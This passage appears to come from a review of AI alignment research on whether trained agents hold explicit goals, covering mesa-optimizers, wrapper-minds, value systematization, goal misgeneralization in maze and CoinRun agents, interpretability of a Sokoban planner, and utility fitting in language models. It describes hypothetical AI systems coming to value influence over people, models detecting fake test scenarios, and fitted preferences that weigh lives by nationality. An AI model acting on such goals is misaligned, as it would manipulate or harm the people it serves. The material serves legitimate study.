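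Such a table contains no predicted states that a model-based utility function could take as input. The theorem therefore establishes the first part of Hibbard's design only in a weak sense, because the information is present but perhaps not in a form that another component could use.

### Search as a compact solution

If each junction in the city has four roads, the map has only 2,000 roads. The map and a short route-finding procedure can replace the table's 999,000 entries. A network with limited capacity, trained on many destinations, might therefore learn something more like the map. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued more generally that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search procedure with a criterion for success may be the simplest solution when a task calls for many different behaviours. They call a trained network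 that searches in this way a *mesa-optimizer*.

The pressure towards compactness favors search, but a search takes time at every decision, whereas a stored rule gives an answer at once. A large network can store many rules, and one that must act after a fixed number of layers has little room for a long search. Language models that write out their reasoning before acting are less limited. Hubinger and colleagues recognized that a preference for fast solutions would work against learned search, so their argument gives a reason to expect such search in some tasks but doesn't prove that it will appear.

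Compactness doesn't favour a single goal either, because the map and the route-finding procedure are the same for every destination. A network could learn both once, with different influences supplying the destination at different times, which would fit shard theory.

### The argument that training leaves only one goal

nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, uses the name *wrapper-mind* for an agent whose whole intelligence serves one fixed goal. People are not like this. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, because what they value develops along with what they know. A wrapper-mind would put all the abilities of the thirty-year-old into pursuing the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. nostalgebraist thinks that such an agent would be disastrous for everyone who did not share its exact goal, but doubts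 that advanced AI has to take this form. Machine learning models generally don't have it. The exceptions are programs such as AlphaGo, whose designers placed a trained network inside a search procedure, and the network plays well even without the search.

A wrapper-mind has an explicit utility function that governs every decision, so it is just the kind of agent that model-based utility was designed for. In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, argues that training pushes agents in this direction. The goal in question is not reward. It is the natural purpose behind a pattern of rewards, such as winning a race. The argument has five steps:

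1. Training keeps changing an agent for as long as it performs badly somewhere, so it settles on agents that need little correction.
2. A rule of thumb, or a collection of shards, serves the purpose only in certain settings. If training is varied enough, any such collection will fail somewhere.
3. To do well in settings it has never seen, an agent must work out new methods as it goes. Those methods will serve the purpose reliably only if the process that generates them is itself directed at the purpose.
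4. Some training situations are so hard that the agent can succeed only by devoting everything to the purpose. Any other goal costs it some of these successes, and training weakens that goal in proportion.
5. Training therefore moves agents towards representing one goal and pursuing nothing else.

Ruthenis illustrates the third step with a boat race. The race might sometimes take place in space, the controls might change, or the agent might have to win by designing the fastest ship or coaching the best pilot. No rule about steering works in all these cases. In each case, the agent must find out what winning means and then do what achieves it.

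Ruthenis's conclusion is weaker than the title suggests, because it is only about the direction in which training moves an agent. Ruthenis accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development, that training may stop partway, as it did with humans, and that the final goal will probably be an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

### Good performance and the structure behind it

A critic in the discussion of Ruthenis's essay points out that the argument confuses how an agent's motives are organized with what they are directed at. An agent that wants something else, and wins races only as a means to it, needs no more correction than one that wants to win. Ruthenis replies that such an agent has in effect made itself pursue the intended goal, and would act differently only in situations unlike those in training, which become fewer as training gets more varied. But the difference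 between the agents' goals matters in those situations.

The critic also questions the organization that the third step requires. An agent needs a way of devising new methods, but this doesn't have to direct everything else. Several shards could each use the same planning ability when they need it, keep whatever methods it produces, and carry on as before. One of the shards might simply be a tendency to stop and think in unfamiliar surroundings. Ruthenis is also unsure about this, and says the part that generates methods could be a fixed wrapper, a product of many interacting shards, or something more convoluted. That concession removes much of the case for an explicit utility function, because training may favour an agent that reliably does what serves the purpose without favouring any particular mechanism.

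The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Training under hardship selects for agents that pursue a single goal under hardship, but those agents could still have other goals at other times. Someone who loves music may forget about it in an emergency and return to it the next day. Similarly, if an influence stops affecting an agent's behavior when resources are short, it doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage in the situations that were supposed to eliminate that influence.

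### An agent's part in its own training

The first step assumes that training will find and correct whatever an agent does badly. But training can correct only what the agent actually does, and that depends on its existing habits. Ruthenis's critic gives the example of a chess program that has learned to protect its king. Suppose a trainer now rewards it only for sending the king out unprotected in front of the enemy's pawns. Because of its earlier training, the program avoids every position that could lead to this, so it never receives the reward and training has nothing to strengthen.

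The critic also cites *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. A boat that happens to circle in a lagoon collects points, gets into the habit of circling, and so rarely reaches the finish. This is weaker evidence because, as Ruthenis found, the game rewards boats for hitting certain objects, so circling was a good way to earn reward rather than an obstacle to it.

Ruthenis answers that training can preserve a useless habit but won't develop it. If a boat always circles once before winning, the win reinforces the circle along with everything else the boat did, so the circle survives. It doesn't become more elaborate, and any change is likely to shorten it, because shorter circles win more races. Likewise, the chess program that never earns reward doesn't get better at anything. General planning needs a long series of small improvements, and training supplies these only if each one helps the agent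 do what training rewards. On this view, planning that serves other ends could improve only if the agent understood its own training and could already plan well enough to manipulate it, for example by making sure to win after any circle that served those ends well.

The critic responds that planning skill transfers. An agent that learns to solve problems while earning reward can use the same skill for anything else it wants, just as people use what they learned at school for purposes their teachers never had in mind. Human evolution, which Turner also cites, supports this. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' planning under harsh and varied conditions, yet people can direct that ability at almost any goal.

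The analogy isn't exact, because gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly, while evolution could affect the brain only through genes. But it counts against the claim that general planning can develop only if it aims at what the system was selected for. For the argument to hold, Ruthenis would have to show that general intelligence requires such an aim. The essay argues that both grow under the same conditions of varied tasks, hardship and curiosity. That makes them likely to occur together to some degree, but one can still occur without the other.

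### Agents that might unify themselves

Even if training leaves an agent with many motives, the agent could later replace them with one. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, gave two reasons to expect this: consistent decisions seem to imply a fixed goal, and an agent with a fixed goal is best at achieving things. He argued that AI systems that aren't wrapper-minds would therefore build them or turn into them. Turner replied that Nesov had offered little evidence for either reason, and that nobody had observed a trained network with a unified search process and a goal active in every situation.

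Meacham and Weisberg rejected the inference from consistency to a fixed goal inside the agent. Another commenter makes a similar point about groups. A civilization of human-like minds might bargain its way to an efficient arrangement. It would then have only an as-if utility, because its behaviour could look from outside like the pursuit of one goal even though none of its members had that goal.

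An agent without a fixed goal wouldn't necessarily be reasonable or easy to correct. In the same discussion, Donald Hobson gives the example of a machine that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, and from then on maximizes staples. Its goal changes because of what it observes, but we wouldn't regard that observation as a reason to change goals.

### Value systematization

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes a more gradual route to a unified goal in the 2023 essay *Value systematization*. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to represent them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Scientists do the same with beliefs, as when Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. The clearest example with values is utilitarianism. Someone may start out caring about honesty, fairness and kindness for their own sake, and then conclude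 that all three matter because they promote welfare. This person can now answer many questions that used to be unclear, but may also lie whenever lying promotes welfare, because they no longer value honesty for its own sake.

Ngo worries that something similar could happen to an AI. If training has taught it to form emotional connections with people and to appear trustworthy, both could become special cases of gaining influence over people. Its behaviour might hardly change at first, because both are good ways to gain influence. The difference would show only when it had a chance to gain influence by some other means. The process can also end well, for example if human morality and cooperation with other AIs merge into goodwill towards everyone.

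In Ngo's account, how far this goes depends on two pressures, one towards simplicity and the other towards conservatism, meaning the preservation of existing values. Neural networks have a known bias towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen it with techniques such as *weight decay*, which pulls parameters towards zero. Gradient descent contributes to conservatism because it changes a network in small steps. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people because a large network can keep more separate values than a brain can.

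Pressure towards simplicity can also make values narrower, so even strong pressure would not always produce a broad goal. For example, an AI that wants resources in general may end up wanting only money if it then trains for a long time where money is the only resource. Ngo calls this *value concretization*.

A value is simple for an agent if the agent can express it in concepts it already uses to predict the world. Systematized values would therefore tend to be about things in the agent's world model, as model-based utility requires. But the agent's concepts would determine the goal, and a designer who wanted a different goal would still have to find the agent's goal and change it.

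Ruthenis, who once held a similar view, objects that something must cause an agent to systematize its values. If an agent values X, Y and Z, discovering a simpler value W that would generate all three gives it no reason to value W instead. It might use W as a shortcut when planning in a hurry, but it would then check the results against X, Y and Z. It would give them up only if it also valued simplicity strongly enough to override them. Ruthenis adds that the evidence for systematization comes mostly from people doing moral philosophy, which is not much like training a network.

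Ruthenis's alternative explanation is that agents translate their values when they reason on a larger scale. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob and is planning for a whole country may try to improve the economy because that would help them both. People sometimes forget that such a goal is only a means and come to care about it for its own sake, but an ideal agent would not.

Ngo answers that the original values were never as definite as X, Y and Z suggest. Many people believe that they should pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, that they should not push a man in front of it to save the five, and that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. These beliefs conflict, and none of them provides a way to resolve the conflict, but a systematic value does. Ngo thinks a capable mind would notice and repair parts of its thinking that don't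 make sense, so it would not need a separate love of simplicity to systematize its values.

But an agent can settle conflicts between its values without systematizing them. Ruthenis suggests that it could add up the strengths of the competing values and act on the total. Another commenter suggests that it could record an exception each time two rules clash, much as expert chess players learn ever finer exceptions to their original principles. Both methods produce a decision in every case and leave the agent with as many values as before. Ngo's account gives a reason to prefer the simpler values that systematizing produces only if the agent, or its training, already strongly penalizes complexity. Ngo accepts that the theory is speculative and that people feel pressure to systematize in some areas much more than others. For example, they argue about the foundations of morality but rarely try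 to derive their taste in food from a single principle.

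## What has been found inside small trained agents

None of these arguments settles what a particular network has learned, but researchers can look inside small ones. The two they have studied in most detail are a network that finds its way through mazes and one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Both learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so any planner or goal inside them must have come from training.

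### The coin at the end of the level

The maze network comes from experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

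An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Training on many different levels taught the agent to cope with new terrain, but not that the reward was for reaching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. This partly supports Ruthenis's claim that varied training pushes agents towards the purpose behind their rewards. But the variety has to separate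 that purpose from the things that accompany it, and a designer may not know what those things are.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In another of the 2021 experiments, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

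Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ: either the agent is pursuing some reward function, not necessarily the intended one, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed policy without a goal. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but the first explanation makes its path more probable (p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)). In a small gridworld, this test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when it started from a new place.

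This test detects whether an agent behaves as if it has a goal. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents search for ways to reach anything, but one of their experiments bears on explicit utility. Their training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict reward. The CoinRun critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Its highest values were for positions just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases. An agent seeking the positions with the highest values would have stopped at the wall.

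A researcher who mistook the critic for the agent's utility function would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. The critic fails CAUSAL because its scores do not guide the agent's choices.

### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes. For each network, they placed the cheese at random within the top-right n × n squares of the maze, using a different n from 1 to 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the network with n = 5. Turner supervised the project, an early attempt to find contextual values inside a trained agent.

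The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so each move depends only on the current image of the maze. When the cheese may be anywhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes and heads for the top-right corner in others. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some point, which they call the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time:

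- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the situation determines which one it acts on.

The three distances support this conclusion to different degrees. An agent with one fixed ranking could also favour cheese that is a few steps away, because training counts later reward for less. The straight-line distance from the decision square is stronger evidence. The agent can't walk through walls, so this distance should make no difference once the number of steps is known. If it does, seeing cheese nearby may itself make the agent more drawn to it. But Mini and colleagues are less sure that straight-line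 distance matters than that steps do, and leaving it out lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent.

Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowers accuracy the most, to 75.9 percent. This might reflect a value that depends on context, but the network may also simply detect cheese less reliably outside the top-right corner, because cheese never appeared elsewhere in training.

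### Moving the cheese inside the network

Each layer of the network holds its activations in *channels*, which are grids of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the agent should act as though the cheese had moved there. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 percent when it was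 elsewhere. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with something else that affects behaviour.

The effect is concentrated where the agent has to choose. Across every open square in 30 mazes, replacements with the cheese at a random location changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent, compared with 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

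The researchers also tried *retargeting*, or editing an agent's internal representation of its goal so that it competently pursues a different one. They set a single activation in one cheese channel to a high value, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success as the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step route exactly only about 1 percent of the time, although it could still arrive after pausing or straying.

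Squares far from the usual path to the corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find.

These edits changed where the agent went, but they may not have changed what it values. Writing a high number into a cheese channel is much like making the agent see cheese where there is none. Similarly, if someone gave the lamp agent a false belief about which room the lamp was in, it would go to a different room, still aiming to light the lamp.

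Another experiment, by Mini and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent moved. The agent then often ignored the cheese, and in most of the mazes they illustrate, it behaved as it did when they removed the cheese from the image. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly, although one might expect it to if the difference measured how much the agent wanted cheese. Subtracting the difference also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

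The best candidate for an edit to a motive is one that drew the agent more strongly to the top-right corner of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared the activations for a maze with those for an altered version in which an open path led further into that corner, then added the difference to the agent's activations. They suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, and that the edit raises it. But subtracting the difference did not weaken the pull, so they did not find a simple way to turn it both up and down. When they combined this edit with subtracting the cheese, the agent ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

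In all of these experiments, the edit may also push the network into internal states that it would not reach naturally, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this often happens with a wide range of editing methods. The risk is clearest when researchers set activations by hand. Activations copied from another maze are at least values that the network produced itself, although it might never produce the resulting combination.

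### A network that plans

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled board and pushes four boxes onto four marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban very well. It has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before every move. It gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 at every step.

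The network plays better if it has extra time to compute before it moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that making a newly trained copy wait six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. Without this wait, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. About 75 percent of these early circles disappeared with the wait, so most of them seem to give the network time to compute.

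In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves by training *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and became more accurate as the network ran for longer.

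A probe can detect information that the network does not use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activations to favour the long one. When the route was for the agent itself, editing the last layer made it take the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for edits in random directions. When the route was for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

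### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels hold the network's plan, so reading it doesn't require probes. Each of these *path channels* stands for a direction. If the "box right" channel has a high activation at a square, the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the plan can include pushing two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

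The plan develops in four ways, which overlap in time:

1. *Seeding.* Filters that respond to the image switch on a few squares of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. *Extension.* Small grids of learned weights, called *kernels*, copy activity from each square to the next one along the path. Some work forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. The kernels for turning a corner are weaker than those for going straight, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue.
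3. *Pruning.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along a path that has hit an obstacle, which erases the last few steps and lets another path grow.
4. *Competition.* Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest path for a box wins.

Experiments support each part of this account. In one level, the researchers forced the activity at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after they strengthened its recurrent connections, which include the extension kernels, it could solve a 40 × 40 level.

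Taufeeque and colleagues found the most direct evidence that the network relies on path channels by wiping the activity these channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute it from the current image. Wiping all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap, since wiping a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

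They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action | 98.9 to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for the agent's movements | 53.2% |
| Box movements, using the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent's movements, using the earlier probe | 20.7% |

The top row is unsurprising, because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action. The measure is also lenient, since an edit counts as successful if it can produce any of the alternative actions. When Taufeeque and colleagues also scored the probe for box movements on each direction separately in 2024, its success rate was 49.3 percent.

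### Does anything in the network rank outcomes?

Part of the network works as a *transition model*, a description of what each action leads to. The extension kernel for "right" encodes that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the negative activity at walls encodes that a box can't go through them. This limited world model describes how things move from square to square, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not find a representation of the whole board as it would look after a series of pushes, which a utility function over predicted boards would need as its input.

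Taufeeque and colleagues nonetheless think that the network has learned a *value function*, an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity, both of which spread along the paths, and the network chooses the strongest path. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger's sense, and that this proves such agents exist.

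Taufeeque and colleagues also report evidence that the path strengths are an unusual kind of value, because they don't reflect a route's length even though every step reduces reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because activity spreads only a few squares at a time, so the shorter route connects first. To test this, they started the network with two unfinished plans for the same box. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, but each had two squares left to complete. The network took the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it took the short one.

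The earlier study used another probe to look for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, score them and select the best. The 2025 study partly corrects this conclusion by showing that plans do compete. But the competition depends on how strongly and how soon a route connects, and doesn't require the network to predict and compare the plans' outcomes.

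The network's goal therefore seems to consist of marked squares. Eight channels mainly mark the targets, and the targets both start the search and stop it. This is enough for a task in which every target is equally good and the aim never changes. The chess program that searches would try to lose if someone reversed its scoring function. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, reversing the activity that targets produce would probably make the targets act like walls. There is no reason to expect the network to start planning ways to keep boxes off them.

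When Bush and colleagues forced the network into a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. They also found that it could adapt its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. Its behaviour is therefore more than habit, because it changes its plan while pursuing the same goal, even though it has no evaluator separate from the process that builds the plan.

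### The five tests

| | DISTINCT | PREDICTIVE | CAUSAL | GENERAL | INDEPENDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Cheese location, but no ranking found | Not shown | Edits act like moving or hiding cheese | No | Doubtful |
| Sokoban network | Target markers, but no ranking found | Predicts moves, but does not score outcomes | Shown for plans, not for the goal | Within Sokoban | Yes for targets, no for path strengths |

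The maze network does poorly on INDEPENDENT because moving the cheese changes both where the agent has to go to get it and whether the agent prefers it to the corner. It is unclear how the network does on PREDICTIVE. A network without memory could still work out a route within its layers, but Mini and colleagues studied where the agent goes and did not test whether it predicts its route.

The edits to the Sokoban network described above changed its routes, but an edit to its goal is still missing. A researcher could write a false target marker into the network and see whether it plans to push a box there. Success would show that the marker guides the search, but, as with the false cheese, the edit might only have made the network register a target that is not there, without changing its goal. A cleaner test would leave the markers unchanged and make the network treat some other object as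 it now treats targets.

### Agents that forage

Both networks see the whole board and have a single task. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied model-free agents in ForageWorld, a more open environment. The agent sees only a 9 × 11 window of a 96 × 96 grid. It must find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

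After training, agents explored each new world in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues examined each agent's choice of where to eat, as of 50 steps before it ate there. Agents favoured places where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. This could reflect a single ranking that weighs all three factors or several separate influences that compete, and the choices alone don't show which.

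Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the agent's position from its memory, and it did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. They take this as a sign of planning without an explicit world model. The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban for two reasons. First, they did not edit the memory to see whether the agent would go elsewhere, so the decoder may have picked up information the agent does not use to choose a route. Second, they had also trained the agent to predict its own position. When agents were trained on reward alone, the decoder did no better than chance, although those agents did as well as the others in small worlds.

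### From one task to many

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more Sokoban networks trained from different random starts, so the result is not specific to one training run. In the network whose training they traced, the competition between directions appeared within the first 1 percent of training. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without memory and in an agent playing a version of Pac-Man. These results make it hard to maintain that model-free training produces only habits.

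It is unclear whether a general agent would plan in the same way. The Sokoban network's channels have the shape of the board, and each square affects its neighbours by the same rule everywhere, so a plan that spreads from square to square suits both the network and the game. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other kinds of network, including the transformers behind language models, might learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not interpret 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels or explain how it decides when to switch between boxes, and a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes alters the network's plan.

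The agent may also lack an evaluator because of its task. A Sokoban player never has to rank finished levels or give up one target to get two others. An agent that faces such choices in training has more use for a common scale for comparing outcomes. Training on many goals might instead teach an agent to take its goal from its instructions, and whatever they describe would then replace Sokoban's marked squares as the goal.

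The maze network's mixed goals are also an unreliable guide. Its training never separated reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, and Langosco and colleagues found that agents sought the cheese more reliably when it could appear in a larger region during training. Contextual goals could therefore result from narrow training and disappear with more variety. But agents were still somewhat drawn to the corner until the region was quite large, and a general agent will meet many features that accompany reward and that nobody thought to vary.

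Researchers have started to apply the same methods to more general systems. Arghal and colleagues, for example, look for a map and a plan inside their language model. A language model learns from a wide range of text about what people want and how they get it, so its goals, if it has any, may not resemble a set of marked squares.

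## Do language models have preferences over outcomes that drive what they do

Unlike the maze and Sokoban networks, a language model can answer questions about which outcomes it prefers. Researchers have fitted utility functions to such answers, with surprisingly good fits. A good fit by itself shows only that the model answers as if it had a utility function. To find out whether the preferences also drive what the model does, researchers have tested whether they affect its work and have examined its activations while it acts.

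### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

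They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the choices. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1) = 84 percent of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and the means serve as the utilities.

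This result was not guaranteed, because utility here may depend only on the outcome described, whereas the function that made a stone a utility maximizer could depend on the action itself. A model that answered at random would have cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Across 23 models, such cycles became rarer as the models got larger, and the largest produced them less than 1 percent of the time.

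Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly equalled the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. As in the umbrella example, a ranking from best to worst would not be enough to calculate these averages.

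According to its fitted utilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. Preferences like these would be a serious safety problem if they guided a model's actions.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that they increasingly do, and offer three kinds of evidence:

- In 20 short scenarios, larger models valued a starting situation roughly according to the endings it was likely to lead to. The pattern vanished when the probabilities were unrealistic. This bears on PREDICTIVE, though a model could also have picked up from text that people value such situations.
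- Simple linear probes could read an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, and did so better in larger models. This bears on DISTINCT but not on CAUSAL.
- When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a certain museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

The open questions are the closest of the three to a test of behaviour, but they are still questions about what the model would prefer. The agreement does not always hold when the choice takes a different form. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences fitted to one-off questions with those fitted to moves in strategic games. Models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questions than in the games. This is evidence against GENERAL,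 since a single ranking should govern both the answers and the moves.

### Offering models what they prefer

Suppose someone offers to light the lamp if the lamp agent writes a good essay. If the agent believes the offer and can write better by trying harder, it should try harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) made language models offers of this kind in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*.

They first repeated the paired-choice procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were as coherent as before.

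Each model then did four writing tasks, which were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. The model wrote each piece twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such pairs.

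They also compared other pairs of prompts, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it:

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
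| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before judging, but the remaining work was still worse than when nothing was at stake.

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to performance for any model on any task. A larger gap between the two utilities did not reliably raise the win rate either (the slope of the win rate on the utility gap was 0.0040, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203). Models did not write better when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when the competition had no stated prize.

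Zhou and Ackerman rule out two simple explanations for the result. A plea for effort improved the work, so the models were not already doing their best. Letting them reason before writing did not improve the essays, so the result does not seem to come from a lack of time to consider the stakes.

The choice of tasks limits what the result shows. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that a strongly worded prompt did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because models already do their best on them. The researchers therefore chose writing tasks. Effort in writing may also reveal little about how a model ranks outcomes, because the model may never compare the consequences of writing well and writing badly. A person with explicit goals can likewise do routine work to the same standard whoever benefits. The experiment is strong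 evidence that the fitted utilities fail GENERAL, but it does not test CAUSAL, because the researchers did not edit a representation of the preferences.

### Invented stakes and missing human data

In one of several objections to the forum post, a commenter suggested that the models could detect that the scenario was fake. No sponsor would really save pandas because of an essay about bicycle lanes, and a model that detected this would have no reason to try harder, whatever its preferences.

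The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the work, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often took the scenario at face value. The effect of harmful outcomes doesn't prove that the models believed in the stakes, because training to avoid harmful requests could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, whether or not it believes the sponsor exists. The written reasoning is more direct evidence, though a model may have doubts that it does not write down.

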